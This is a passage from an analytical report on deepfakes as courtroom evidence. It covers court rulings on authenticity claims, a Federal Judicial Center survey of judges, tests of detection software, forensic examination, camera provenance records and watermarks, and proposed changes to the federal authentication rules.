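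The court never ruled on whether the evidence was authentic. Prosecutors asked it to dismiss the charges against the innocent person but gave no reason in the public file. The details came out in open court only in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant. The guilty plea makes this the clearest known fabrication among these cases. The researchers do not explain how anyone discovered it, so it is unclear whether the fake looked wrong or other evidence exposed it.

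### Recognising a room and a tattoo

State v. Amyda began when a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never recovered the device that made the video and could not establish the file's history. A jury convicted the defendant, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction on 9 October 2026, as Brown (2026) reports in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*.

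The defendant argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the recording was made. The court disagreed, because Iowa's rule, like the federal one, allows circumstantial proof of authenticity. The defendant also objected that the video was a copy. Iowa courts generally accept copies unless there is a genuine question about the original, and his lawyer offered only well-known examples of deepfakes and no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

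The victim's testimony therefore settled the question of admissibility. It was strong evidence against an ordinary mistake, such as confusing the defendant with another man, but weaker evidence against a deepfake, because she had been asleep and had no memory of the event to compare with the video. Someone with pictures of her, her bedroom and the defendant's hand could have put the same details into a fake. But few people would have had all those pictures, so her testimony narrowed the list of possible forgers.

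Iowa's Court of Appeals had also relied on the video's appearance when it upheld the conviction earlier in the year, writing that the video showed no sign of being artificial. That is weak evidence that it was real, because people in the experiments often accepted good fakes.

New York's highest court took a much stricter view of similar evidence in February 2026. In Matter of M.S., a family court case, one side offered videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The court held, by four votes to three, that a match between the furniture and other details in the videos and those in the real room was not enough to authenticate them. According to extracts reprinted by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the majority reasoned that most fabricated videos take details from real pictures and alter only what the forger wants to change. The majority also pointed to the technical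 skills of a person who had had custody of the videos.

The dissenting judges thought the majority had accepted speculation. Judge Singas called the deepfake claim "patently baseless" and asked what kind of expert the court would now require whenever someone made such a claim. Judge Troutman asked how anyone could prove a video was genuine if circumstantial evidence was not allowed.

The majority was right that a matching room is weak evidence that a video is real, at least if the possible forger had access to the room or to pictures of it. But technical skill is also weak evidence of forgery, because millions of people have it and current tools require very little. The two decisions are partly compatible, because the Iowa victim recognised much more than furniture and the New York court was considering a particular person who might have altered the videos. Still, a lawyer who argued only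 that a video could be fake would probably have done better in New York than in Iowa.

### Claims of fakery without evidence

Most other courts have treated the deepfake defence much as Iowa's did. In R. v. Medow, an Ontario court tried a man for impersonating and obstructing a police officer and for an assault that caused the officer bodily harm. The officer's body camera and car camera both recorded the encounter during a traffic stop, according to CANTECH Law's *That's not me, that's a deepfake!* (2026). The court accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but rejected the defendant's unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated the body camera footage, as Lee explains. Both cameras belonged to the police, so the second recording did little to rule out manipulation by the police.

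In R. v. Cheng, also from 2025, another Ontario court agreed that people can manipulate electronic records and said that judges must therefore consider carefully how much weight to give them. This is compatible with Medow, because a general risk of fakery can be a reason to examine an exhibit closely but not to reject it. The Canadian Judicial Council suggests that a real challenge might include unexplained edits, gaps in a file's history, a missing original or a reason for someone to fabricate the evidence.

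In DeMissie v. Ford, a Nevada plaintiff who had sued over a confrontation with casino security said that someone had inserted speech he never uttered into police and casino footage. As evidence, he cited a 2.44-second jolt in the casino video, which he argued could not occur naturally. The police department's systems administrator replied that the department could not add audio or video, and a forensic analyst for the casino's owner reported that its files were authentic. The judge also watched the footage and saw no sign of alteration.

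The plaintiff offered nothing in reply and lost. The people who vouched for the footage worked for the organisations he accused, or had been hired by them, so their evidence was less independent than it might seem. But it was still much better than his personal belief. He also had the burden of proof, because he was asking the court to penalise the other side for tampering with evidence.

Requiring a party to produce evidence of fakery can be unfair if that party has no way to get it. In United States v. Martinez, a defendant asked to inspect the original equipment that had captured his wiretapped calls, because he claimed that some recordings were fake. A federal court in California refused, reasoning that the government could authenticate the recordings by describing the system that made them, and that the defendant could make his argument to the jury. This defendant may have had no good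 reason for the request, but one with a good reason might get the same answer. Capra criticised the result for a different reason, telling the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that unsupported arguments about manipulation should not reach the jury.

Courts have sometimes kept juries from hearing arguments that evidence could be fake, or overturned verdicts after lawyers made such arguments. In United States v. Peterson (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily people can fake text messages, because the defence had not connected it with the messages in the case. In Lee v. City of Troy (2021), a federal court in New York overturned a verdict for the defence after its lawyer told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Neither case depended on modern AI, but the same reasoning would apply to a general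 demonstration of deepfakes.

These rulings have probably stopped some dishonest attacks on genuine evidence. They do not show that every failed attack was dishonest or mistaken, because a court can reject a claim for lack of evidence without proving that the recording is genuine.

### When the prosecution must prove that something is fake

When the alleged crime is making a deepfake, the usual positions are reversed, and the prosecution has to prove that the content is fake. In September 2026, a New Hampshire jury acquitted the influencer Jaxen Cole in the state's first deepfake prosecution. Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, links the verdict to the difficulty of proving that content is AI-generated when it looks almost real.

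Prosecutors in such a case must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the content is fake, and jurors' ability to spot fakes by eye would be little help against a strong generator. It can therefore be hard to exclude a convincing deepfake from evidence or to convict someone of making one. But Cole's acquittal is not a finding that the content was genuine, because jurors don't give reasons for an acquittal. They may have doubted that the content was synthetic, that Cole had made it, or that some other part of the offence had taken place.

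### What federal judges reported

Individual cases can't show how often the problem arises. From 15 to 30 January 2026, the Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal judges to help the rules committee decide whether it needed a new rule. The Center invited every district, magistrate and bankruptcy judge, and the judges of the Court of International Trade and the Court of Federal Claims. Of those invited, 931 (45%) replied.

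The Center defined a deepfake as a realistic but inauthentic image, video or audio clip, made with AI, that conveys false information. It asked whether any litigants had challenged a video, photograph or recording as a deepfake. The results appear in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules.

| Type of judge | Replies | Response rate | Reported a deepfake challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
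| District | 449 | 42% | 6 |
| Magistrate | 299 | 46% | 7 |
| Bankruptcy | 173 | 55% | 2 |
| International Trade | 5 | 42% | 0 |
| Federal Claims | 5 | 22% | 0 |

Only 15 judges, fewer than 2%, had seen a challenge, while 914 had not and two did not answer. Of the 15, ten had seen one challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four. That makes a total of 24 to 28 challenges. Nine of the 13 district and magistrate judges who had seen a challenge had seen it only in civil cases.

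Even this small number includes some cases that were not really about deepfakes. The researchers could trace only four of the cases that judges mentioned:

- In one, a party did claim that AI had generated or manipulated audiovisual material, but filed its expert report too late. The court's order therefore says little about how to decide such a claim.
- In another, the lawyers were arguing about a zoomed-in clip of video that the court had already admitted.
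- The third was the prosecution of the Texas informant.
- In the fourth, the court file contained no sign of any dispute about evidence.

None of the four produced a ruling on whether AI had made or changed a recording.

Judges who had faced a challenge were less likely to require an initial showing from the challenger than other judges expected to be. Eight had required some initial showing before they looked into the matter, and nine had not. (These figures include the two judges who skipped the first question.) Of the judges who had never faced a challenge, 82% said they would require such a showing. The difference may be due to the cases, since a judge who can see at once that something is wrong may not need to ask the challenger for more.

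The Center also asked what the challenger would have to show. Of 679 judges who had never faced a challenge but described what they would require, 42% wanted minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, and 35% would accept an argument that gave a reason for suspicion. Only 3% wanted an expert. About 13% mentioned a direct attack on the recording, such as a visible "tell", and 8% mentioned outside facts, such as the person shown never having visited the place in the recording. A challenger can't point to a tell in a flawless fake, so outside facts would matter more as fakes improve.

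Of the judges who had not experienced a challenge, 55% said the rules should change, compared with five of the 15 who had. With so few judges in the second group, the difference could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that judges find the problem manageable once they encounter it.

### Disputes and fakes that leave no record

The survey measured how often litigants had challenged recordings, not how often they had submitted fakes. Its count would include any genuine video that a party falsely called a deepfake and leave out any fake that nobody questioned. If the Mendones case had been in federal court, the survey question might have missed it, because it was the judge who became suspicious.

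Reported cases have the same problem. As Hazlett says in Mach's article, nobody detects a successful deepfake, so the number of fakes that courts discover doesn't show how many fakes litigants submitted. Ten discoveries in a year could mean about 20 submissions if courts catch half of all fakes, or about 1,000 if they catch one in a hundred.

The fakes that courts discover are also unlikely to be typical. If litigants submitted 20 crude fakes and 200 good ones, and courts caught 80% of the crude ones and 2% of the good ones, courts would discover 16 crude fakes and four good ones. Anyone who read only the resulting cases would conclude that four fifths of courtroom deepfakes were crude, when fewer than a tenth were. The Mendones videos may therefore be better evidence of which fakes courts catch than of which fakes people submit.

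Even when someone suspects that a recording is fake, the court may never rule on it. The party who offered the recording may withdraw it, or the two sides may settle. Two judges in the survey said that a concern about authenticity had never developed into a challenge they needed to decide. A court can also decide a case on other grounds. In Bryan v. City of Philadelphia, a man claimed that the authorities had convicted him with AI-manipulated police body camera footage. The federal court found that he had brought some claims too late and others through the wrong procedure, so it did not have to decide whether the footage was genuine.

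The survey did not cover state courts, which handle nearly all divorces, custody disputes, protection orders and small claims. In an NBC News article that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reprinted, Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, imagined his wife cloning his voice to make a threatening message and taking it to a courthouse. He thought a judge would sign a restraining order against him "every single time".

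In the same article, the California judge Erica Yew said she knew of no central place where courts could report deepfakes, and she believed AI-generated or modified evidence was much more common than public reports suggest. Stoney Hiljus, who chairs the Minnesota courts' committee on AI, had heard from judges who thought they might be seeing such evidence but didn't know how to approach it. These accounts come from state courts, which the survey left out, but they are impressions, and judges who lead efforts on AI may hear about suspected fakes more often than their colleagues do.

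Even less is on record in Canada. Mach found no reported civil ruling there on an attempt to use a deepfake as evidence, and Hazlett said the criminal cases had mostly involved the deepfake defence.

### Rare fakes or missed fakes

The count may be low because people rarely offer deepfakes in court. A litigant who submits one may lose the case, as the Mendones plaintiffs did, and may face prosecution. A lawyer who knowingly helps could lose the right to practise. Furman reported that the committee relied partly on this explanation when it decided in May to wait before proposing a rule.

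The small number of challenges supports this reading better than the small number of proven fakes does. People don't need to detect a flaw in a recording to know that they never said or did what it shows. If fakes of litigants' own words and actions were common, many of those litigants would be expected to have objected, even if they couldn't prove anything. If opponents challenged 80% of fakes, and all of the 24 to 28 reported challenges were correct, the judges who answered would have had at most about 35 fakes in their courts over two years. Some of the challenges probably concerned genuine recordings, which would make the number of challenged fakes lower.

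But the 80% is only a guess, and it would be too high for some kinds of evidence. An insurer wasn't there when a pipe burst, so it can't tell from memory that a photograph of the flood is fake. Defendants who default or plead guilty may never formally challenge the evidence, and a judge may not remember a challenge that the lawyers dropped after a brief conversation.

The other reading is that fakes are already fairly common, but courts and opposing parties miss them or deal with them without leaving a record. In a Forbes article that the committee also reprinted, digital forensics expert Lars Daniel pointed to insurance claims. McLarens, a British firm that assesses such claims, reported a 300% rise in suspected fake documents in early 2023, and the insurer Allianz described a similar increase in manipulated images, video and documents. Some disputed claims become lawsuits, so courts would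 probably see some of the same material. However, these figures cover suspected fakes, and a large percentage rise can start from a very small number.

The count may also be out of date. Capra had earlier found no reported cases that raised deepfake issues. His April 2026 memorandum described four federal cases from that year in which someone alleged a deepfake: DeMissie, Martinez, Bryan, and Burnley v. Valentin (the Virginia dispute over a recorded telephone call). That looks like an increase, although he may also have found more cases because lawyers and judges had begun to use the word "deepfake" more often.

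The first reading is more convincing for federal courts through 2025, at least for recordings of what the opponent said or did. The survey barely covers photographs of damage, which the opponent may be unable to check from memory, and doesn't cover state family and small claims courts at all. The second reading could easily be right in those settings.

A random audit would provide better evidence than case reports or surveys of judges. Researchers could select recordings that courts had admitted without a challenge, then trace each to its original device and to independent records of the event. If they checked 300 and found no fakes, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such recordings were fakes that their checks could detect.

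## Tests of detection software, forensic examination and records of origin

Tracing a recording to its original device can help a court decide whether the recording is genuine without relying on anyone's eyes or ears. A court could also use detection software that scores the file, or a signed record that the camera attached to it. All of these methods are sometimes wrong, so the court needs to know how often they miss fakes and how often they cast doubt on genuine recordings.

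### How a detector scores a file

A detector is usually a neural network trained on thousands of recordings labelled real or fake. Training adjusts the network's internal settings until its answers mostly match the labels. Developers don't specify which features it should use, so it may learn to recognise blurred edges around a swapped face, or something irrelevant, such as a file format that happened to be common among the fakes.

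Some detectors score individual frames of a video and average the results, while others also analyse how the picture changes from one frame to the next. Detectors typically output a number between 0 and 1 and label a file "fake" if the number exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. A score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean the file has a 90% chance of being fake, because that chance also depends on how well the developers calibrated the scores and how common fakes are among the files tested.

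Researchers often report a detector's AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it scores a random fake higher than a random genuine item. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. But a detector that scored every fake 0.3 and every genuine item 0.1 would also have an AUC of 100%, even though it would label everything genuine at a threshold of 0.5. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 tools on the same images and found a milder form of this problem. Some tools that ranked images well made much worse decisions at the default threshold.

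### Old detectors and new video generators

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on silent five-second clips of one person speaking. The test set had 271 real clips and 2,420 synthetic ones from seven recent generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. All nine detectors had been trained on FaceForensics++, a collection of manipulated faces published in 2019.

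The table shows the best and worst detectors on this test and on Celeb-DF++, a collection of face swaps and talking faces. The last column gives accuracy on an even mixture of real and fake clips, with the threshold set so that the detector mislabels real and fake clips at the same rate.

| Detector | AUC on Celeb-DF++ | AUC on recent generators | Accuracy on recent generators |
|---|---|---|---|
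| DFD-FCG | 94.3% | 49.8% | 50% |
| ForAda | 75.6% | 56.6% | 54% |
| GenD-PE | 89.9% | 69.7% | 64% |
| Effort | 78.7% | 44.0% | 44% |

The detector with the best score on Celeb-DF++ performed at chance on the new clips. It did worse on those from commercial generators, with an AUC of 34.5%, which means it gave the real clip the higher "fake" score in about two thirds of comparisons between a real and a fake clip.

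People recognised 52.6% of the synthetic clips and 76.0% of the real ones, an accuracy of 64% on an even mixture. Among the detectors, only GenD-PE did about as well. The comparison slightly favours the detectors because researchers used their knowledge of which clips were fake to find the threshold that balances the errors, and a court would have to choose a threshold without that knowledge. Even at the balanced threshold, a "real" label from GenD-PE has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.8, which would raise the probability that a clip is genuine from 50% to 64%.

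These results mostly show that detectors trained on old fakes perform badly on new ones. A detector trained on clips from Veo 3.1 would probably recognise more of that generator's clips, but a forger can use a generator released after the detector's last update. *Deepfakes in Court* describes the contest between forgers and detectors as a game of cat and mouse.

### Files that people have shared or altered

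Detectors also do worse on material from the internet. According to *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), the DFDT detector had an AUC of around 99% on controlled collections but 80% to 81% on WildDeepfake, whose videos came from the web. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark of deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024, and that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on it.

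The same paper cites a benchmark from the company Sumsub in which simple changes to image quality defeated most open-source detectors. Heaton, Cleary and Navin, in *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, warn that basic filtering can make AI-generated content harder to identify. A forger might unintentionally make a detector less effective by sending a video through a messaging app that compresses it. Genuine exhibits have often been compressed too by the time they reach court.

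Detectors can do well on a benchmark by relying on incidental differences between the real and fake files. If the fakes are more heavily compressed than the real pictures, for example, software can tell them apart by the compression. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the apparent progress in detection to shortcuts like this. Shykula and colleagues tried to remove such clues by giving all their clips the same length, resolution and video format.

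Commercial tools may do better than free ones. In the test by Deshmukh and colleagues, the five commercial services had the best median performance, ahead of seven general-purpose AI models and 24 open-source detectors. Some open-source detectors, however, matched the best general-purpose models. The researchers chose images they expected to be difficult, such as real scenes edited with a phone's AI tools.

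Their collection contained 79 fakes and only 21 real images, so a program that called everything fake would have scored 79%. The small number of real images also makes it hard to measure false alarms. Even if a tool had accepted all 21, its actual false alarm rate could plausibly have been as high as 13%. The general-purpose models that judged the Montreal evidence photographs raised no false alarms on 200 real pictures, which is stronger evidence of a low false alarm rate, but they missed many of the fakes.

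AI can also alter a recording without making it misleading. According to Digital Watch's *Report calls for new regulations as AI deepfakes threaten legal evidence*, people increasingly use AI to clean up real footage. A detector might correctly find traces of AI in a sharpened security video that still shows what happened. The court would then have to find out what the editing software changed, which a single detection score can't show.

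### Detector scores as expert evidence

Suppose the defence in the assault case runs the clip from the lodge through a commercial detector and gets a "fake" score of 0.87. To put that score before the jury, the defence would normally need an expert whose testimony satisfies Rule 702. The judge must be persuaded, on the preponderance standard, of four things:

- The expert's specialised knowledge will help the factfinder.
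- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- The expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. Most detectors easily meet the first criterion, but the second is harder because the error rate depends on the file. The lodge clip shows a fight, lasts forty seconds and was filmed on a moving phone, so a false alarm rate measured on steady five-second interview clips is a poor guide to a detector's reliability on it.

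Uncertainty about how often a detector flags genuine exhibits can change the conclusion drawn from its result. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 exhibits, 100 are fake and the detector catches 60 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 900 genuine exhibits, a flagged exhibit has a 57% chance of being fake. If it flags 15%, the chance is only 31%. An expert who can't say which rate applies can't tell the jury whether a flagged exhibit is probably fake.

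Heaton and colleagues note that detectors often need recalibrating when new AI tools appear, so an expert would need the error rate of the version that scored the exhibit. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Deepfakes in Courtrooms* adds that tools can give different results when run on the same content more than once. A party could easily run a detector several times and submit only the most helpful score, so a court should ask for all the scores.

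A proposed Rule 707 would make it harder for a party to avoid these questions by filing the software's report without calling an expert. Furman listed the proposal in December 2025 as out for public comment. According to the text in U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), a machine's output would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the same evidence from a witness would have to meet them. The proposal exempts "simple scientific instruments", but a deepfake detector clearly isn't one.

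Rule 702 doesn't stop a judge from considering a score when deciding a question under Rule 104(a). But under the current sufficiency standard, credible testimony from the bystander would normally be enough to admit the clip despite the score. The score would then be useful mainly as evidence for the jury, and Rule 702 applies to that use.

### What a forensic examiner can check

A forensic examiner can investigate much more than a score. In Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025), Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics, recalls that judges often asked for the negatives when photographs were new to courts. The closest modern equivalent is the phone that supposedly made the recording. An examiner would usually want to copy its contents and then look at several kinds of evidence:

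- **The original device.** A phone may keep thumbnails, backup logs and a database entry for each video. If the clip first appeared on the bystander's phone as a download, she probably didn't film it with that phone.
- **Metadata.** The file may list the time, the camera model and any editing software. These details can expose a careless forger, but anyone can change them with free software.
- **Compression history.** Most programs compress a video again each time they save it, which can leave traces of an earlier version. Uneven traces may show that someone changed part of the picture. But messaging apps also recompress videos, so signs of a second compression don't prove tampering.
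- **Lighting and geometry.** Shadows from one lamp should point back to that lamp, and parallel lines should appear to meet at a common point. This kind of analysis can survive heavy compression, but it needs clear shadows or straight edges, which a dark and shaky clip may not have.
- **Sensor traces.** The pixels in a camera's sensor differ slightly in their response to light, which leaves a faint pattern in its pictures. An examiner can compare the pattern in the exhibit with test pictures from the same phone. Compression and image stabilisation weaken it, and a skilled forger with access to other pictures from the phone may be able to copy it.

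Capra has drawn up a similar list of eight kinds of fact that could support a claim of fabrication, including odd metadata, a missing original file and gaps in the chain of custody (the record of who has held an exhibit). At most two of the eight concern things a person could see or hear in the recording, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026).

Researchers have tested software on deepfakes much more often than they have tested examiners. In the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, intelligence analysts with forensic experience judged images by eye, without the original device or file history. A full examination could therefore be considerably more accurate, but a court shouldn't assume an expert is accurate just because the examination was long.

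Clear signs of tampering are usually stronger evidence than the absence of such signs. Suppose, for illustration, that examiners find signs of tampering in 70% of fakes and mistakenly in 5% of genuine recordings. A finding of tampering would be 14 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine recording, while a clean result would be only about three times as likely for a genuine recording as for a fake. If forgers got better and examiners caught only 20% of fakes, a clean result would be only about 1.2 times as likely for a genuine recording, which is hardly better evidence than a juror's opinion.

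Joseph Pochron, who investigates digital evidence for the consultancy Nardello & Co., said in 2025 that even forensic investigators didn't yet have the technology to help track the chain of custody for deepfakes, according to Axios. Heaton and colleagues warn that courts could become extremely slow if every disputed voicemail or screenshot needed a forensic investigation. Most parties to small disputes couldn't afford an examiner.

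### How a camera can sign a recording

A provenance record tells a court where a file came from and how it has changed. The best-known technical standard for such records is from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Video Depositions in the AI Age Is Treacherous for Testimonies*. The records are called Content Credentials, and they work roughly like this:

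1. A camera or program calculates a hash of the picture or video and puts it in a record with other details, such as the device, the time and whether AI made the content.
2. It signs the record with a private key, a secret number that nobody else should have. A certificate links the key to a manufacturer or other organisation.
3. If someone edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program can add a new signed record that refers to the old one.
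4. Anyone with suitable software can recalculate the hash and check the signatures. If somebody has changed the content without updating the record, the hash won't match.

A valid signature is good evidence that the holder of the key signed the content and that nobody has changed it since. If the bystander's phone had signed the lodge clip as she filmed it, the defence could not plausibly argue that someone had swapped the defendant's face into it afterwards.

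But the signature wouldn't prove that the punch happened. She could have filmed a screen playing a deepfake, or a fight her friends had staged. Someone might have stolen the key or found a flaw that made the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken. An image generator can also produce a valid record, which may correctly describe the picture as AI-generated. Jurors would need to know what the record contains as well as whether the signature is valid.

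Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, argues that these tools may create false confidence in content marked as genuine. This could easily happen in court, where jurors who see a recording labelled "verified" might stop asking who filmed it and what it shows.

Similarly, an ordinary chain of custody can't show that an item was genuine when the chain began. Judge Erica Yew, quoted by Heaton and colleagues, imagines someone giving a county clerk a forged vehicle title, which the clerk adds to the official records. The forger could later obtain a certified copy, and every step from the clerk's office to the courtroom would be properly documented.

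### Why a missing record means little

Content Credentials often don't survive ordinary sharing. Social networks and messaging apps may remove them or recompress the file so that its hash no longer matches the one in the record. A screenshot is a new file without the original record. Because the survival rate depends on how people shared the recording, a court could learn little about a particular exhibit from an average rate.

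The next table uses invented figures to show how much a missing camera record should matter. It assumes that no fake carries a valid record and that a recording had a 50% chance of being genuine before anyone checked for a record.

| Genuine recordings that start with a record | Records that survive sharing | Chance that a recording without one is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 43% |
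| 90% | 90% | 16% |

When few cameras sign their files, a missing record of origin is almost no evidence that a recording is fake. It would become suspicious only if nearly all cameras signed their recordings and nearly all the records survived. Even then, a court should ask how the recording reached it, because a file taken straight from a new phone should probably still have its record, while one forwarded through several group chats might not.

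Some people also have good reasons to remove a record of origin. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical filmmaker who films corporate wrongdoing and wants to give the footage to reporters anonymously. Information about the file's origin could reveal who she is. If the footage later became evidence in a lawsuit, its record might be missing because she had removed it to protect her identity.

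### Marks from the companies that make generators

AI companies can instead mark their own output. Google's SynthID, for example, embeds a watermark that software can detect but people can't see. Such a watermark can survive some changes that would remove ordinary metadata. But Deshmukh and colleagues point out that watermarks and Content Credentials depend on voluntary adoption, so they can't help with generators whose makers don't take part.

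OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* says the company has released public tools for identifying images and audio from its own models. A positive result could be very useful to someone challenging an exhibit, but a negative result wouldn't rule out another company's generator or a model that the forger ran on their own computer.

Farid has proposed that AI companies also store a fingerprint of each image they generate, with details of when they made it and for whom. Courts could then ask each company whether an exhibit was one of its own, as Government Technology reports. This wouldn't depend on a mark surviving in the file. But an ordinary hash wouldn't match if someone cropped the image or changed a single pixel, so companies would need fingerprints that tolerate small changes. They would also have to keep a huge database of what their customers had made, which raises privacy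 problems.

A watermark can also create doubt about a genuine photograph. If someone used an AI editor to brighten a real picture of a damaged car, the edited copy might carry a mark although the damage was real. An opponent could also make a marked copy and circulate it to support a deepfake defence. The owner could respond by producing the unmarked original, if she still had it.

### What the technology companies told the committee

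The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules opened its meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026 with a panel on deepfakes. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said AI images kept improving and that she did not expect a scientific method for detecting them to exist in the future. She also said that each company had its own watermarking system, so there was no universal way to check content. She expected these systems to improve but never become completely reliable.

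Devin Norder, a director of product management at Meta, told the committee that people can't distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media, and that synthetic media now takes little time or money to make. The first claim is a little too strong. In the test by Shykula and colleagues, people called 53% of the synthetic clips fake, compared with 24% of the real ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, although they still accepted nearly half the fakes.

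Both speakers have professional reasons to favour records of origin. Anderson works with C2PA, and Norder has worked on Content Credentials and on watermarks for Meta's generated media. Their employers also sell or distribute tools that generate synthetic media. If courts came to rely on records instead of detection, the companies that run the record systems would become more important.

But this interest doesn't explain everything Anderson and Norder said. Anderson admitted that watermarks would remain imperfect and that her industry had no common system, and these admissions are unlikely to help sell one. Both also know a great deal about the technology. Their statements about current systems deserve more weight than Anderson's prediction, because nobody can yet test whether future detectors will fail.

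The panel also included Farid, computer scientist V.S. Subrahmanian of Northwestern University, James Horan of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a forensic expert witness, and a litigation support lead from the federal defender system. Brinsa writes that coverage focused on the industry warnings. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) is one example.

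Other work by Farid and Subrahmanian suggests less pessimism about technical help. Farid's fingerprint proposal would let courts identify some fakes without finding flaws in them. Subrahmanian helped run the experiment with home videos of everyday activities, which found that people and software together detected deepfakes better than either did alone. That finding applies to low- and medium-quality face-swap videos, so it doesn't directly contradict Anderson, who was talking about steadily improving AI images.

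### Combining the methods and paying for them

The cheapest checks, such as asking for the original file and phone, should come before anyone hires an expert. If the file has Content Credentials, checking them takes a few minutes. An independent copy may help more than running a second detector. If a bystander filmed a fight, for example, this could be a copy they sent to a friend that night.

Detection software could help the parties decide which exhibits need further examination. If the software labels an exhibit "fake", that might justify examining the phone it came from. When other evidence points to fabrication, the inquiry shouldn't end just because the result is "real". Running several detectors adds little if they were all trained on the same old collection of fakes. An examiner who studies the phone's storage is more likely than another such detector to notice something the first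 one missed.

The court also has to decide who pays for testing. At present, a party who calls an exhibit fake usually has to find and pay for the evidence. Under draft Rule 901(c) in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026), a challenger who produced enough evidence that an exhibit was fake would shift the burden to the proponent. That would help a victim of a deepfake, but a proponent with a genuine recording might need an expert she couldn't afford.

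The camera creates records of origin automatically, which makes them look cheaper, but someone with an old phone may not have one, and the more useful records may belong to somebody else. Brinsa argues that courts will increasingly depend on a file's history and that someone usually owns that history. For example, a telephone company may hold the call log, and a cloud service may hold the upload time.

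Public bodies could pay part of the cost. Police departments could buy body cameras that sign their footage, and courts could fund a shared forensic service for cases where the parties have little money. The service would need to publish its error rates on the kinds of recording it examines, including compressed phone videos and real receipts. Without those rates, a tenant and a landlord who received a free report would not know how far to trust it.

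## Proposed changes to the authentication rules

The sufficiency standard assumes that jurors who have heard both sides can usually tell a genuine recording from a fabricated one. Most reform proposals reject that assumption, at least for jurors who can only look and listen. They differ on who should decide instead and on how much an opponent must show before a court investigates. The most developed proposal is Rule 901(c), which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted but not approved.

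### The first federal proposals

Delfino first proposed that judges, not juries, decide whether evidence is authentic. She said studies were beginning to show that jurors can't really detect deepfakes, according to Law360. By her account, the committee dismissed the idea "out of hand" after discussing it at a hearing in October.

Her proposal works only if judges would identify fakes more reliably than jurors, and the experiments give little reason to expect this if both rely on their eyes. But a judge can hold a hearing, order a party to hand over a phone, and consider material that jurors may not see. The jury's remaining role is harder to settle. If the judge's ruling were final, jurors would have to treat a recording as genuine even if several of them had noticed a flaw that the judge missed.

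Grimm and Grossman proposed a balancing test for electronic evidence challenged as fabricated or altered. In an early version, the challenger first had to show that fabrication or alteration was more likely than not. A later version required the challenger to show only that a jury could reasonably find it. Once the challenger had shown this, the judge would admit the item only if its value as evidence outweighed its prejudicial effect on the challenger. The committee considered a proposal from the pair in November 2024, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025).

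This test addresses the worry that jurors can't put a shocking recording out of their minds even if they suspect it is fake. The experiments with fake confessions support that worry. But the test is hard to apply because a recording's value as evidence depends almost entirely on whether it is genuine. A video of the crime may be the best evidence in the case if it is real but is worthless if it is fabricated, so the judge would have to estimate the chance of fakery before weighing anything else.

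Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) reports that at the same meeting the committee backed drafting two rules, one on deepfakes and one on machine-generated evidence. The deepfake rule became draft Rule 901(c), which replaces the balancing test with a direct test of whether the item is authentic.

### How draft Rule 901(c) would work

The version that Furman sent to the committee's parent body in May 2026 has four stages:

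1. The opponent gives reasonable notice before trial that it will present evidence of fabrication, unless the court excuses this.
2. The opponent presents enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that generative AI fabricated the item, in whole or in part.
3. If the opponent succeeds, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise the judge excludes it.
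4. If the judge admits the item, the opponent can still argue to the jury that it is fake.

The second stage applies the sufficiency standard to the challenge to the exhibit. If reasonable jurors could disagree about whether a recording is authentic, both sides can meet that standard. Such a dispute goes straight to the jury under the present rule, but under the draft the party offering the recording would first have to persuade the judge that it is authentic.

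The draft covers any kind of item, including documents, and also applies to self-authenticating evidence under Rule 902. A certificate with a matching hash would therefore no longer be enough to authenticate an item once the opponent had made its showing. Brinsa explains that the rule would not cover an exhibit that its own proponent presents as a fake. The Justice Department had worried that defendants charged over AI-generated images of child abuse might try to exclude the images as inauthentic.

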